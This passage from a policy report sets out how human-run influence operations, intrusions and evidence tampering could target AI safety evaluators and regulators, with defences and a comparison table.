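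As of early December 2026, nobody has published evidence that an influence operation changed a safety test, a release decision or an evaluator's conclusion. The lack of known cases is more informative here than it is for secret tampering, because operators who want to persuade a large audience have to show it their material. It is less reassuring about small campaigns, since a dozen false emails to one official could easily go unnoticed.

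Agencies and developers can protect themselves partly by judging submissions on their evidence instead of counting them. They can also set decision rules in advance, because a vaguely worded safety framework leaves more room for public pressure than one that states which results require a pause. Platforms can help by giving independent researchers the data behind their takedowns, including how many real people saw the posts. Evaluators need legal and personal support for staff who become targets, and should publish their funding and conflicts of interest before an opponent publicizes them.

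An attacker could combine these activities with the intrusions and tampering described earlier, for example by stealing a draft report, altering the original and using false accounts to publicise whichever version does more harm. The defences differ because each activity leaves different traces.

| | Attack on the oversight process | State intrusion | Influence operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The evidence behind a safety decision, or the people who assess it | Model weights, research secrets and internal communications | The beliefs of the public, officials or a few chosen individuals |
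| Access needed | Ability to change, withhold or fake evidence, often from inside | Entry to private systems, or a recruited employee | Public accounts; stolen material helps but isn't necessary |
| Visibility | Hidden before the decision and for as long as possible afterwards | Hidden, though large transfers of data may reveal it | The message is public or sent to chosen people; the operators' identity is hidden |
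| Measure of success | The developer or regulator makes a decision it would not otherwise have made | The attacker obtains the information and can use it | The audience changes its views or actions; the Breakout Scale measures only how far the message spreads |
| Main defence | Protected original records, and independent repetition of important tests | Restricted access, network isolation and monitoring at the higher security levels | Exposure with data on reach, and decisions based on evidence rather than volume |
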